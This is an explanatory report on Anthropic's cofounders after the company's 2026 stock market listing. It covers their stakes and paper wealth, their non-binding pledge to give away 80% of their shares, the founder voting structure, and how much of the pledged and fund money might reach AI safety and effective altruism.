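# Anthropic's cofounders: their fortunes, their giving pledges and Jack Clark's policy work

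## Who are the five cofounders, and how rich did Anthropic make them?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Seven people left OpenAI, now its main rival, to found it in January 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company as chief executive and president. The other five are Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public for the first time, which made its founders multibillionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares.

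Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must balance this purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. This legal form does not limit how much a founder's shares can be worth.

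### The five and their work

Kaplan and McCandlish, both physicists by training, are the first two authors of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which they and their colleagues published in 2020 while working with OpenAI. The paper measured how a language model's prediction error falls as the model gets bigger. The error followed a power law, shrinking in proportion to N raised to the power −0.076, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Each doubling of the model therefore cuts the error by about 5%, as long as training data and computing power do not run short. Similar curves held for data and computing power. These results let a laboratory predict roughly how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer and McCandlish its chief architect.

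Brown was the lead author of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and Clark were co-authors. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, and it could translate, answer questions or do simple sums from a handful of examples in its prompt, without further training. Brown is Anthropic's chief compute officer.

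Olah leads the company's research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. He did early work on the subject at Google and then at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues traced how some of the units in an image-classifying network combine into others. Detectors for wheels and windows, for example, feed into a detector for cars. Clark, a former technology journalist who ran policy at OpenAI, heads the Anthropic Institute and holds the title of head of public benefit.

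Benjamin Mann, the second author on the GPT-3 paper, is arguably an eighth founder. He has worked at Anthropic since it began, and many people call him a cofounder. Anthropic acknowledges this in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, but does not count him among the seven. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, explains that Mann does not belong to the separate company through which the seven jointly cast a controlling vote. He is also not listed in the prospectus's table of large holdings, so the size of his stake remains private.

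### Two guesses at the same stake

Before October 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could say with confidence how much of the company the founders owned. Private companies do not have to publish their shareholders' stakes, and an Anthropic spokesperson declined to discuss the founders' stakes. Journalists therefore guessed a percentage and multiplied it by investors' latest valuation of the company.

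In January 2025, when Anthropic was negotiating a funding round at a $60 billion valuation, Forbes estimated that each founder was worth at least $1.2 billion. Around the turn of 2026, after a September 2025 round had valued the company at $183 billion, the estimate was $3.7 billion. Both estimates imply a stake of about 2% each, so they tripled because the valuation tripled, not because of new information about who owned what.

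In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Forbes estimated each of the seven cofounders' stakes at $16.6 billion in *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*, while Bloomberg, whose figure NDTV reported, put each stake at almost $8 billion. Both used the same valuation, so the whole gap comes from their guesses about how much of the company each cofounder owns. Forbes assumed just over 1.7%, and Bloomberg assumed under 1% (about 0.8%, working backwards from the $8 billion).

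### What the prospectus showed

Anthropic made its first public filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In the filing's ownership table, which gives holdings as of 30 September, Lichtenberg found seven nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each, totaling 1.69 billion.

The filing gave no single total for Anthropic's shares, but it gave enough information to estimate one. Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into a fund for public purposes and described them as 5% of its fully diluted shares, meaning all the shares that would exist if every stock option, stock award and convertible note became shares. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion, so a holding of 240 million shares is about 1.4% of the company.

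Investors in the May round paid $589.01 a share, equivalent to $58.90 after Anthropic split its common stock ten for one in September. At that price, each stake was worth about $14 billion. Forbes's estimate was roughly a sixth too high, and Bloomberg's was more than two fifths too low.

Lichtenberg adds two cautions about the $14 billion. The investors in May bought preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack, so the founders' shares may have been worth somewhat less. Each founder's count also includes about 2.2 million options, which cost money to exercise. The table does not give the exercise prices, but this matters little because the options are under 1% of each holding.

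Published percentages for the same holdings differ because they are fractions of different totals. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gave each founder 3.6% to 3.7%, which is correct as a fraction of the voting common shares. Each founder has about 1.8% of the much larger total of 13.4 billion shares that existed once the listing was complete, excluding options and notes. Multiplying a percentage of one total by a valuation based on another gives the wrong value for a stake, but multiplying the number of shares by the share price avoids this error.

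FutureSearch (2026), a research company that ranks the largest AI fortunes, estimates Mann's at $13.2 billion as of the first day of trading. It started from an estimate that matched Bloomberg's $7.98 billion for him in May and scaled it up with the share price. But Bloomberg had the other seven at almost the same figure in May, and theirs turned out to be far too low. Mann's may be too low as well, or he may own less than they do. FutureSearch's range runs from $7.9 billion to $22.3 billion, and the top assumes his stake is as large as each of theirs.

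### The listing

On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. A day later it enlarged the sale to 980 million shares and set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). When the offering closed, Anthropic reported a total of 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026).

Nearly all of the money went to the company. Existing holders sold only 23,648,646 of the shares, exactly 3,378,378 for each of the seven founders. That number was apparently chosen to raise $250 million per founder, since it comes to almost exactly that at $74, the middle of the expected price range. At the final price of $83, each founder sold 1.4% of their holding for about $280 million before fees and tax.

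Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17 (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026). According to the news aggregator AiSeek, they fell to a low of $73.85 the following week (*Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (*Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*, 2026). On 4 December they rose another 4.1% while most AI stocks fell, according to an AI-written market note on a Chinese financial site (新浪财经, *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？*, 2026). That would put them at about $126.

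FutureSearch, drawing on the final prospectus, puts Jack Clark's holding after the sale at 238.9 million shares.

| Price | Per share | Clark's 238.9 million shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private round, May 2026 | $58.90 | $14.1 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $19.8 billion |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $23.2 billion |
| Second close, 20 November | $88.30 | $21.1 billion |
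| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $17.6 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $25.4 billion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $28.9 billion |

The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) matches the offer price, while $23 billion matches the price at the end of the first day. In October, Lichtenberg had also calculated that each founder would have between $27 billion and $29 billion if Anthropic listed at $2 trillion, or about $118 a share. That valuation was circulating on Wall Street but wasn't in the prospectus. Two weeks after the first day of trading, the share price had passed $118, which had looked far too optimistic when the price was $83.

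The other four have almost the same amount as Clark:

| Cofounder | Shares, 30 September | Shares after the listing | Value at $121.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | 244.2 million | 240.8 million | $29.1 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 million | 240.0 million | $29.0 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 million | 239.5 million | $29.0 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 million | 239.0 million | $28.9 billion |
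| Jack Clark | 242.3 million | 238.9 million | $28.9 billion |

McCandlish's row does not add up. For Brown, Olah, Kaplan, Clark and both Amodeis, the October count minus the 3.4 million shares sold equals the later count, to within rounding. By the same calculation, McCandlish should have ended with about 228.4 million shares, but FutureSearch gives him 240.0 million. The difference of 11.6 million shares was worth about $1.1 billion at the first day's close, and neither Lichtenberg nor FutureSearch explains it. The later count is the better one to use because it comes from the later document. It puts McCandlish level with the others, whereas the first filing had him last.

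### Why most of it is wealth on paper

The five together held about $145 billion of Anthropic stock at the price of 3 December. They cannot sell any more of it until November 2027 because they agreed to a 365-day lock-up, a period after a stock market listing in which existing holders may not sell. So far, each has received about $280 million from the offering, before tax. For Clark, that is about a hundredth of the market value of his remaining shares.

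Other holders can sell sooner, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Employees, former employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shortly after the company publishes its 2026 results. By early February the number of tradable shares will have more than doubled from the 1.127 billion in the offering. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the article, argued on 20 November that so much new supply could push the price down over the coming year.

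The stock then rose to a record within two weeks. This is weaker evidence against Kramer than it looks, because the first of those later blocks could not yet be sold. Some new demand is also coming, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 share index on 21 December, and funds with more than $800 billion in assets that track the index will need to own the stock. Whatever the net effect on the price, the founders have to wait through nearly all of it before they can sell.

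Even in late 2027, the seven would struggle to sell all their shares at the quoted price. They hold about 1.67 billion shares, 1.5 times as many as Anthropic and its founders sold in the entire offering. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, about half of what the seven own, and that was an unusually busy day. Selling their whole stake quickly would push the price down, and tax would further reduce what they received.

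FutureSearch adjusts its ranges slightly for the lock-up. It subtracts nothing for the 80% that the founders have promised to give away, because the pledge is about future giving and the founders still own the shares.

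## What have they promised to give away, and how binding is it?

The founders' promise to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares is not legally binding. It names no recipients and has no deadline.

### From an essay to a prospectus

At the start of 2025, outsiders knew little about what the founders planned to do with their money. Some of the most interested outsiders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. When Forbes reported that all seven founders were becoming billionaires, people on an effective altruism forum could do little more than search for the founders' names on a public list of donors.

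Dario Amodei gave the 80% figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026. He warned that AI could concentrate wealth enough to break society, argued that rich people have an obligation to help prevent this, and wrote that all of the cofounders "have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion at the time, according to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), so the pledge was worth about $21 billion. Effective altruists repeated the figure second-hand in their forums, where one estimate had the pledge's value growing to more than $40 billion within a few years.

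Anthropic reworded the pledge in its October prospectus, writing that each founder had pledged to dedicate "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The company also called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, to whom or through what kind of organization. Because the pledge names no recipient, no charity could sue for the money.

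The change from "wealth" to "personal equity" makes little difference today, because almost everything the founders own is Anthropic stock. It will matter more as they sell. Under a promise about wealth, a founder who sells shares and invests the money elsewhere still owes 80% of it, along with 80% of any growth. A promise about equity could cover only the shares a founder still holds when the giving begins, because the wording sets no date for counting them. On that reading, about $224 million of the about $280 million each founder received from the listing would no longer be pledged. But the newer wording is easier for outsiders to check, since companies publish some shareholdings and nobody publishes a founder's total wealth.

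The seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, worth $140 billion at the offer price of $83. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the pledge as $112 billion, or 80% of that. Four weeks earlier, Sataua had estimated $79 billion using the last private price of $58.90. At the 3 December closing price, 80% of the shares the founders still hold would be worth about $162 billion. Each founder would keep a fifth of their own shares, worth nearly $6 billion.

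### Why give shares instead of cash?

Founders can give more to charity by donating shares than by selling them and donating the cash, because the sale is taxed. If a founder sells shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing, nearly the whole $1 million is taxable gain. The top federal rate on such gains is 23.8% (a 20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income), so the founder owes about $238,000 and has about $762,000 left to give, before any state tax. If the founder donates the shares instead, the charity can sell them tax-free and keep the whole $1 million. The founder can also deduct the full $1 million from taxable income, within annual limits, compared with about $762,000 for donating the cash.

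A donor-advised fund lets a donor take a tax deduction now, before deciding which charities to support. It is an account at a charity that specializes in running such accounts. The donor gives up ownership of whatever goes in and later recommends grants to other charities, with no deadline. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes points out. The donor can't take back shares given to such a fund, but the money may take decades to reach anyone who needs it.

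Dario Amodei has already used these funds. Lichtenberg found from the prospectus's ownership table that they hold 4.6 million shares he donated, worth about $380 million at the offer price. Amodei no longer owns these shares but still votes them under proxy agreements. Lichtenberg mentions no such shares for Clark, Kaplan, Olah, Brown or McCandlish. They may still have given some away, because the table includes donated shares only if the founder kept the votes.

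Those 4.6 million shares are equal to about 0.3% of the 1.35 billion shares the seven have promised. The published holdings show no other shares that the founders can't take back. Some effective altruists have suggested pressing the founders to make the rest of the pledge legally binding. Putting it in a will would do little to bind them, since a founder can rewrite a will. Moving the shares irrevocably into a foundation or a donor-advised fund would make the pledge binding, even if the founder had not yet chosen the final recipients.

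The lock-up may delay such transfers. It lasts until November 2027 or, according to Canelakes, until Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027, if that happens first. Some of the founders' shares could be released earlier, around the 180-day mark in mid-May. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If the founders' restrictions also cover gifts, large transfers of their shares are unlikely before May.

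### Giving away shares without giving up control

In most companies, a founder who gives away shares also loses votes, which is a reason to put off giving. Anthropic's founders do not have this problem. Anthropic's prospectus sets out a plan to issue a single Class F share to a company that the seven own together. This share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and no claim on profits. Holders of Class A shares, the kind Anthropic sold to the public, split the other 49.9%.

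Sataua explains that a founder has to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing to remain a member of the joint company. For Clark that is about 4.8 million shares. He could give away the other 98% and still help decide how the Class F share is voted. The 80% pledge would leave him with ten times the minimum.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes limits on the arrangement. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

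The founders also cannot elect the whole board, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to elect a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to be independent and to have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) counts four directors elected by the trust and three by the general vote, in which the founders have their majority. The existing trustees, not the founders, choose new trustees.

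How far this restrains the founders is debatable. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders get their own class of stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. But giving away shares doesn't change the founders' powers or the trust's, as long as the founders stay above the 2% minimum. A founder therefore cannot plausibly claim to be delaying giving to protect Anthropic's independence.

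### What the founders have said and done

Kaplan was interested in philanthropy long before he had a fortune. At a Hertz Foundation event in April 2025, he recalled a car journey with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, on their way to a gathering for an academic fellowship. They spent the ride discussing how careful research might show where donations would help most. As students they had almost nothing to give, and Kaplan joked about their "largesse", in remarks that Pollard quotes. Where donations help most is the central question in effective altruism, but we can't tell from Kaplan's story where he would give money now.

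Brown and Clark may have made an earlier, smaller promise. Giving What We Can, which has roots in effective altruism, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign. Someone named Tom Brown was the 1,214th, and someone named Jack Clark was the 4,002nd. Both names are common, and the effective altruists who noticed them were unsure whether the signers were Anthropic's cofounders, so it is safer not to count either signature as a founder's.

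Only one large gift has made news since the listing, and it is also hard to attribute. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC that an Anthropic founder would make a large donation in the coming weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. He gave neither the donor's name nor the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). The donor could be any of the seven, since each received about $280 million from the listing, before tax, and could make the gift in cash without touching their locked-up shares. The pledge's wording leaves unclear whether a cash gift would count toward the promised 80% of "personal equity".

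The pledge's phrase "philanthropic causes" is also broad enough to cover the gift, if it goes ahead, even though a savings program for American children is far from the global health, animal welfare and AI safety work that effective altruists usually fund.

### How have other billionaires' pledges turned out?

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death, but nobody enforces the promise. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, counts eight signers who fulfilled the pledge among the 22 American signers who had died.

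The true number may be nine. The report counts 13 others who gave less than half, which makes 21 people and leaves one unaccounted for. That person may be Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune. Some estates are still unsettled, so the count could rise further.

Among the living Americans who signed in 2010, Collins and colleagues found only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had already given away half. This partly reflects their method, which divided a signer's total gifts by those gifts plus the signer's present wealth. If someone with $2 billion gives away half and the remaining $1 billion grows to $4 billion, they score only 20%. This matters a good deal here, because the combined wealth of the 2010 signers who are still billionaires has grown by 283%. A promise to give 80% of one's shares avoids this problem, because a founder who hands over that fraction has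 kept the promise whatever the price does afterward.

The founders' pledge is weaker than the Giving Pledge in that it sets no deadline. A signer of the Giving Pledge has until death to fulfill it, and then anyone can check the result. A founder could hold every share for 40 years without clearly breaking the promise.

The institute is a progressive think tank, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential* notes, and it wants higher taxes on wealth. That is a reason to be cautious about its recommendations, but less so about a simple count of who gave half. The sample is a bigger weakness because it has only 22 people, and signers who died within 15 years of the Giving Pledge's launch were presumably older than Anthropic's founders are now and had less time to give.

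Signers who fell short of half still gave something, so the 8 in 22 figure also doesn't mean that the founders will give 36% of what they promised. The 2010 group has given an estimated $206 billion in total. Still, the record is reason for some doubt that the founders will give the full 80%. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI's dangers and promise to give this group of donors more urgency.

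About 80% of the $206 billion went to private foundations, and the Institute for Policy Studies counts that money as given even if the foundations have not yet spent it. The founders could keep their promise in the same way, years before most of their money reached a working charity.

### What public records would show

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, some of the founders' gifts of shares will have to be disclosed. Directors, executive officers and anyone with more than 10% of a class of voting stock must report changes in their holdings to the US securities regulator, and since 2023 they have had to report gifts of shares within two business days. These rules cover both Amodeis, who sit on the board. Whether they cover the other five founders depends on whether Anthropic treats them as executive officers, or the law treats all seven as one large shareholder because they vote together.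 The reports give the date and the number of shares but don't have to name the recipient.

If a founder sets up a private foundation, its tax return will list its assets, its large contributors and its grants. These returns arrive late, so a gift made in December 2027 might not become visible until November 2028.

Gifts to donor-advised funds are harder to trace. The charities that run these funds publish lists of their grants but do not have to disclose which donor's money paid for each one. Collins and colleagues could trace only about $5 billion of the 2010 signers' gifts to such funds, and they think the true figure is almost certainly higher. If a founder gives 80% of their shares this way, the public may see the shares leave but never learn which causes the money supported. Cash gifts are even harder to trace. If the Trump Accounts donor pays from the proceeds of the listing, no share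 report will record the gift, and the public will learn the donor's identity only if the donor or the government announces it.

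## How much money could reach AI safety and effective altruism, and what would it do?

Anthropic has three large sources of charitable money besides the founders' pledge. The company has put shares into a Public Benefit Fund, its employees have pledged shares, and the company has promised to add to what employees give. At the offer price of $83 a share, these three come to about $136 billion, compared with $112 billion for the founders' pledge. Very little of the money has reached a working charity, and none of the three reserves a fixed part for AI safety.

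### Who controls the Public Benefit Fund?

Anthropic announced the Fund on 18 October 2026 and gave it 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and $102 billion at the 3 December close.

The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this form lets it switch between kinds of giving, so it could make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Because Anthropic owns the Fund, it has not yet parted with anything. The shares will benefit outsiders, and cost the other shareholders something, only when the Fund sells them or gives them away.

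Anthropic's board therefore controls the Fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus, so four trustees could choose most of the directors who oversee about $100 billion. The founders' votes decide the other three board seats.

In October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund day to day or who would receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Canelakes reports that a month later the company was still promising details "in the coming months" and had set no timetable for giving. Until Anthropic publishes the Fund's rules, outsiders can't tell whether a future board could take the shares back.

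The Fund may also grow, because the board can add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which puts the first threshold at $124.50. Anthropic's shares seem to have passed that level on 4 December, barely two weeks after the listing. If one day's price is enough, the board can already add about 340 million shares, worth some $42 billion, though it doesn't have to.

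The later steps are ambiguous. Suppose the share price reaches $249, three times the $83 baseline. If each step adds half the baseline, the company has passed four steps and the Fund could hold 13% of it. If each step is 50% above the last, the company has passed only two and the Fund could hold 9%.

### What have the employees pledged?

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. For each share an employee pledges to charity, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. The added shares are Class N, which carry no vote on general matters but usually become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

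TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the match will add about $53 billion. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, traces both figures to one number in the prospectus, the more than 550 million shares Anthropic has reserved to meet pledges that employees made before 30 September. At TechCrunch's price of about $95 a share, the reserve is worth a little over $52 billion.

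The $23 billion is less certain because it depends on how many pledges earn the higher, 3-for-1 match. TechCrunch's two figures imply an average match of 2.3 shares for each share pledged, so about two thirds of the pledged shares would get the higher match. Employees would have pledged only about $17 billion if all the shares got it, and about $52 billion if none did.

The middle figure of $23 billion is nearly $9 million per participant, if all of them still work at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. A few early employees with very large holdings probably account for much of the total.

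The reserve is far too small to match the founders' whole pledge. The seven have promised about 1.35 billion shares. Matching those 1-for-1 would take more than twice the reserve, and matching them 3-for-1 would take about 4 billion shares, nearly a quarter of the company. The size of the reserve doesn't settle whether a founder, who is also an employee, could have a smaller gift matched.

### How the $156 billion adds up

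TechCrunch's total of $156 billion is the sum of the Fund, the employees' pledges and the match. Since all three consist of shares, it is easy to work out the total at other prices:

| Source | Shares | At $83 | At $95 | At $121.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $80 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 242 million | $20 billion | $23 billion | $29 billion |
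| Employee match | about 558 million | $46 billion | $53 billion | $68 billion |
| Total | about 1.65 billion | $136 billion | $156 billion | $199 billion |

Neither this table nor TechCrunch's total includes the founders' pledge. Adding it brings the total to about $248 billion at the offer price and about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the fully diluted company. That share is close to the figure of about 20% that Anthropic gives for all the pledges and the Fund together.

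If donors paid out the $136 billion evenly over ten years, they would raise annual American giving by about 2% from the $617 billion given in 2025. Faisal compares the $156 billion with that year's giving and gets about a quarter. Canelakes makes the same comparison with $144 billion, the total at a later and lower share price. Both comparisons are misleading because they set a stock of wealth against a single year's giving.

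### How much of it is for AI safety?

Anthropic's announcement of the Fund gives AI safety researchers little reason to expect most of its money. Anthropic says there that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because such work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The Fund is meant for other things, and the main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The Fund could still pay for outside safety research, but nothing published commits it to doing so.

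Anthropic has also recently committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits to help the organizations use AI, and $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits. None of these is an AI safety research program.

The employees' money is more likely to reach these causes, because employees choose the charities themselves and many people expect some of them to favor effective altruism. Faisal names GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty charities, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, as likely recipients, along with AI safety research. But Pollard finds that the employees' priorities are still unclear. The philosopher Peter Singer told him that the new wealth is a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Animal welfare groups also hope for a share.

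Timing is another obstacle. Many employees must wait until spring 2027 to give away most of their shares, and those who then use donor-advised funds can leave the money there for years. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects this generation to give quickly. He may be right, but he has a business interest in saying so because Anthropic works with Daffy on employee giving.

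Even a small fraction would matter because existing funders are small by comparison. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, an average of roughly $700 million a year across all its causes. In early 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research.

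If a tenth of the employees' pledges and the match went to AI safety, the field would receive about $6.6 billion at the offer price. Spread over ten years, that would be nearly as much each year as Coefficient Giving has averaged across everything it funds. The tenth is only an illustration, but it shows that AI safety could change a great deal while receiving under 5% of the $136 billion.

A larger estimate covers several companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, about 6% of American giving. Pollard calls the estimate "napkin math", and donors often give much later than they intend. If donors paid out only 5% a year, the usual minimum for a US private foundation, giving $37 billion a year would require about $740 billion in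 assets. Anthropic's four sources, at the offer price, are about a third of that. Reaching $37 billion a year would therefore require either much larger fortunes at other companies or donors who give much faster than foundations have to.

### Should other donors give before the money arrives?

If a lot of money is coming to a cause, a donation today may do more good than the same donation in a few years, because by then the best projects will no longer be short of funds. Coefficient Giving acted on this reasoning in July, when it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, saying it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "we want to spend faster in response to these trends".

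Suppose a cause's annual funding will grow from $100 million to $400 million over the next three years, and each doubling of its budget does the same amount of additional good. An extra dollar would do four times as much good today as in three years. A donor who waits until then would have to quadruple the money, a return of about 59% a year, to do as much good as giving now.

Anthropic's share price doubled between May and December, so someone who holds the shares might hope for such a return. A donor who wants to be useful whether the shares rise or fall still has good reason to sell early and hold something else, because other people's Anthropic pledges depend on the same share price. If the shares quadruple, those pledges will quadruple too, and the cause will have even more money than expected. If the shares collapse, the cause will be short of money just when this donor has little to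 give.

Donors still have several reasons to wait. In the example, the supply of good projects stays fixed, but new money can create more of them by paying for training and new organizations, which would give later donors better choices. The forecast may also be wrong for a particular cause. Anthropic's employees could give heavily to global health and leave some areas of AI safety as poorly funded as before, and a donor who had rushed to give to those areas would have gained nothing by it. The case for giving now is therefore strongest for projects that will help a cause use the later money well.

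GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared to reach more people quickly if the donations come. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the transfers, so this year it secured investment in a supply chain that can provide many more phones at about $15 each.

### Who would decide where it goes?

It would be harder for the AI safety field to grow this fast. GiveDirectly can repeat its program in another village, but a safety research project needs people who can do the research and a grantmaker who can tell whether it is any good. Giving away $1 billion a year in grants of $1 million would take a thousand such decisions a year. Kumar Garg, whose organization Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". His work gives him an interest in saying so, but the number of grants to assess supports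 his point.

Grantmakers could save effort by making fewer, larger grants, but that would favor established organizations over new ones and make each mistake more expensive. They could also hire more staff, though many of the people best able to judge safety research are busy doing it, some of them at Anthropic.

Effective altruism has already lost one large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's main backers until the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. His charitable fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

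Anthropic's shares are a safer basis for giving than FTX's money was, because they trade on a public market and a charity that receives them can sell them and keep the cash. But having thousands of Anthropic donors protects charities less than it might seem, because all the donors' wealth depends on one share price. A group that had hired staff based on pledges valued at the first day's opening price would have lost a third of its expected income by the following week's low.

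### Would safety groups go easy on Anthropic?

Many AI safety groups study or criticize the leading AI companies, including Anthropic. They may judge Anthropic more gently if they come to depend on donors whose wealth rises with its share price. This concern holds only if the amount they receive also depends on the share price and they believe that criticizing the company could lose them funding.

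The field will likely come to depend on Anthropic donors if even a small fraction of their pledges reaches it, because it has so little money now. It would depend on them less if each group limited how much it took from them, but few nonprofits find it easy to turn down money.

Once a donor-advised fund sells its Anthropic shares, later changes in the share price no longer affect how much it can give from the proceeds. The Public Benefit Fund has the most lasting link to the share price, because a higher valuation raises the value of its shares and also lets the board give it more of them.

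Anthropic's leaders can keep the votes attached to donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote two charities' Anthropic shares, so the charities cannot use those shares to vote against management. This makes little practical difference, since the founders have a majority of the general vote anyway.

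It is less clear that a group would lose funding for criticizing Anthropic. A critical report from a small nonprofit is unlikely to move the share price of a company worth over $1 trillion, so donors would have little financial reason to punish it. They would have more reason to punish a group that successfully campaigned for a halt to AI development. Social pressure is a more ordinary danger. Many of the donors work at Anthropic and presumably think well of it, so a group that hopes for their support may avoid annoying them without being asked.

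Employees who give through donor-advised funds can stay anonymous. This makes it harder for a group they fund to flatter a particular donor, and harder for readers of the group's work to learn who paid for it.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who fund most of Coefficient Giving's work, were early investors in Anthropic, so they faced this problem before the employees did. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This addresses the concern that their grants might make them richer, but it does less to address the worry over grantees, because a nonprofit that still holds the shares will have more to give if Anthropic does well. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received the stake, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares or which causes it supports.

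Selling donated shares promptly would help more. So would paying several years of a grant in advance, because a group that already has its money for the next five years can risk offending its donors.

### Does the giving buy goodwill?

Some also suspect that Anthropic gives to improve its reputation. It announced the Public Benefit Fund eight days before its first public filing, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) cited CNBC's remarks on the timing as important context. Some of the other gifts plainly have business uses. Claude Corps gives at least 400 nonprofits a $10,000 grant each and free credits for Anthropic's product, and it may leave them with staff who are used to working with the product.

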